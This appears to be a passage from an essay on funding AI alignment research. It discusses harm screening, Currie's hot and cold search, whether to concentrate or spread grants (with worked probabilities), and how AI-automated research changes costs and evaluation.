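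For this check, a funder can ask reviewers only whether a project might do harm, not whether it is promising, and so let unorthodox but harmless ideas through. But reviewers who know too little about a project to judge its promise may also misjudge its dangers. The proposals that no reviewer can assess, which *triage* draws at random, are therefore riskier in alignment than in most fields. A funder could limit the random part of its budget to types of work with less potential for harm, and reject unfamiliar proposals to train more capable systems unless somebody can vouch for them.

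Having several funders makes this problem worse. If each of five funders independently has a 10 per cent chance of mistaking a harmful project for a safe one, the chance that at least one pays for it is 41 per cent. Having several funders helps a good unusual project in the same way, because it needs only one supporter. Funders could keep most of that benefit by telling one another when they refuse a project as dangerous, while still judging each project's promise independently.

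### Does research on existential risk need more exploration?

Existential risks, which include some of the risks from advanced AI, threaten the survival of humanity or civilisation. Currie's *Existential Risk, Creativity & Well-Adapted Science* distinguishes two ways for a research community to look for solutions. A "cold" search works methodically through nearby possibilities, and a "hot" search jumps to distant ones. Currie argues that modern science encourages cold searches because careers depend on the approval of colleagues, peer review favours projects with predictable results, and the head of a large laboratory who takes a risk also risks the jobs of junior staff.

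Cold searches may suit many fields, but Currie thinks that existential risk needs hotter ones for three reasons:

- The events have no precedent, so researchers can't build a theory from past cases.
- The systems involved are hard to isolate. A severe solar storm, for example, would disrupt satellites, trade, transport and politics at once, and each disruption would affect the others.
- Researchers don't know all the possible sources of risk or which questions will turn out to be useful. In the language of the models, they do not even know the dimensions of the landscape.

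Exploring widely usually costs more than exploring nearby, but Currie points out that it need not be riskier for people who know very little about the landscape. If a community has no reason to think it started near a good solution, staying close to its starting point is also risky.

Alignment research fits this description only in part. Experimenters can run the same AI system thousands of times, change one thing and compare the results, which they cannot do with a solar storm. The first two reasons therefore apply less to these experiments than to whether their findings will hold for much more capable systems. The rapid replacement of research agendas suggests that the third reason applies more broadly.

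Currie says that the choice of remedies needs further work, and he doesn't conclude that funders should use lotteries. He asks that any experiment with these remedies include safety nets for researchers whose livelihoods it puts at risk. A steady grant provides that kind of safety net, unlike a lottery. He also notes that a community can explore widely even if all its members search nearby, as long as they form groups that are far apart. For alignment, this suggests that a funder could get much of the variety it wants by supporting fairly ordinary work on several separate agendas, without having to find unusually adventurous people.

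One of his examples suggests another use for the money. For more than a century, palaeontologists divided dinosaurs into two groups by the structure of their hips. In 2017 Baron and colleagues published a family tree that drew the main division elsewhere. Critics reanalysed the evidence but could not clearly restore the old tree, and researchers could then take seriously a range of hypotheses that the old division had ruled out. An alignment funder might likewise pay people to test an assumption that many agendas share. If the assumption failed, researchers in all of those agendas would have a reason to explore approaches further from their own, even if the funder chose its grants in the same way as before.

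### The case for concentrating on the best agendas

The best argument against spreading money so widely is that an alignment method may be of little use until someone has finished it. Developers need tools that work on real systems, and turning a good idea into one can take a large team several years. Sixty people with $50,000 each may all make a promising start but have no time to continue. If reviewers can tell even roughly which agendas are most likely to succeed, a funder with a short horizon should give those agendas enough money to finish.

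Suppose that the funder's experts name two agendas that would have a 20 and a 15 per cent chance of success with $5 million each. If the chances are independent, funding both gives a 32 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. The funder could instead give ten agendas $1 million each. How well that works depends on what the smaller grant can do:

| Each agenda's chance of success with $1 million | Chance that at least one of ten succeeds |
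|---|---|
| 1% | 10% |
| 2% | 18% |
| 5% | 40% |

Spreading the money is better if $1 million gives the average agenda more than about a 3.8 per cent chance of success, which is close to a fifth of the best agenda's chance with $5 million. Spreading is therefore better when most of an agenda's chance of success comes from the first million, while concentrating the money is better when agendas differ widely in quality and reviewers can see it, or when large teams achieve disproportionately more than small ones.

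The general evidence on research funding gives reasons both to concentrate money on the best projects and to spread it more widely. Even noisy scores help reviewers find the better projects, but large grants bring diminishing returns. Nobody has comparable figures for alignment agendas.

Concentration is also riskier if the favoured agendas share an assumption. In the example, two agendas that would fail for the same reason have hardly more than a 20 per cent chance of success between them. A funder that backs only a few agendas should choose ones that are unlikely to fail together, even if that means passing over the one with the second-best prospects.

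### If AI systems do the research

As AI systems do more of the work of research, a given sum should pay for more projects. In Sakamoto's formula, this helps equal grants much more than a lottery. With 60 per cent of the money in the competition, halving the cost of a project lengthens an unsuccessful researcher's average stay from 10 steps to 62 under equal grants, but leaves it at about three under the lottery. In the $10 million example, equal grants of $50,000 would become large enough again if automation cut the minimum cost of useful work from $80,000 to $40,000. The minimum could instead rise if independent researchers had to buy a lot of computing to keep up.

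Cheaper projects are not necessarily more varied. AI systems learn from existing research, so their first ideas will probably be close to it. The grant proposals that researchers write with AI are already more generic, which suggests the same. A thousand copies of one system resemble a thousand newcomers from the same laboratory. In Sakamoto's terms, q would be near zero, and in Currie's terms, the search would be fast but cold. People with unusual starting points might then be worth more to a funder than before, because they could direct automated researchers to areas that the systems would not have tried on their own.

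The cost of judging results may not fall as fast as the cost of producing them. If automated researchers produce ten times as many findings and nobody can tell which matter, the funder gains little, and checking for harmful projects becomes harder too. The funder might then do better to pay for ways of assessing alignment work than for more of the work.

A funder also has a reason to wait, because research may become much cheaper. If a project costs $100,000 today and $10,000 in three years, the same money will then buy ten projects. Waiting makes sense only if the results still arrive early enough to change how developers build advanced AI. A funder could therefore postpone projects with clear, measurable goals, which are the easiest to automate, and pay now for work that needs years of human thought or that would help to decide what the automated researchers should do.
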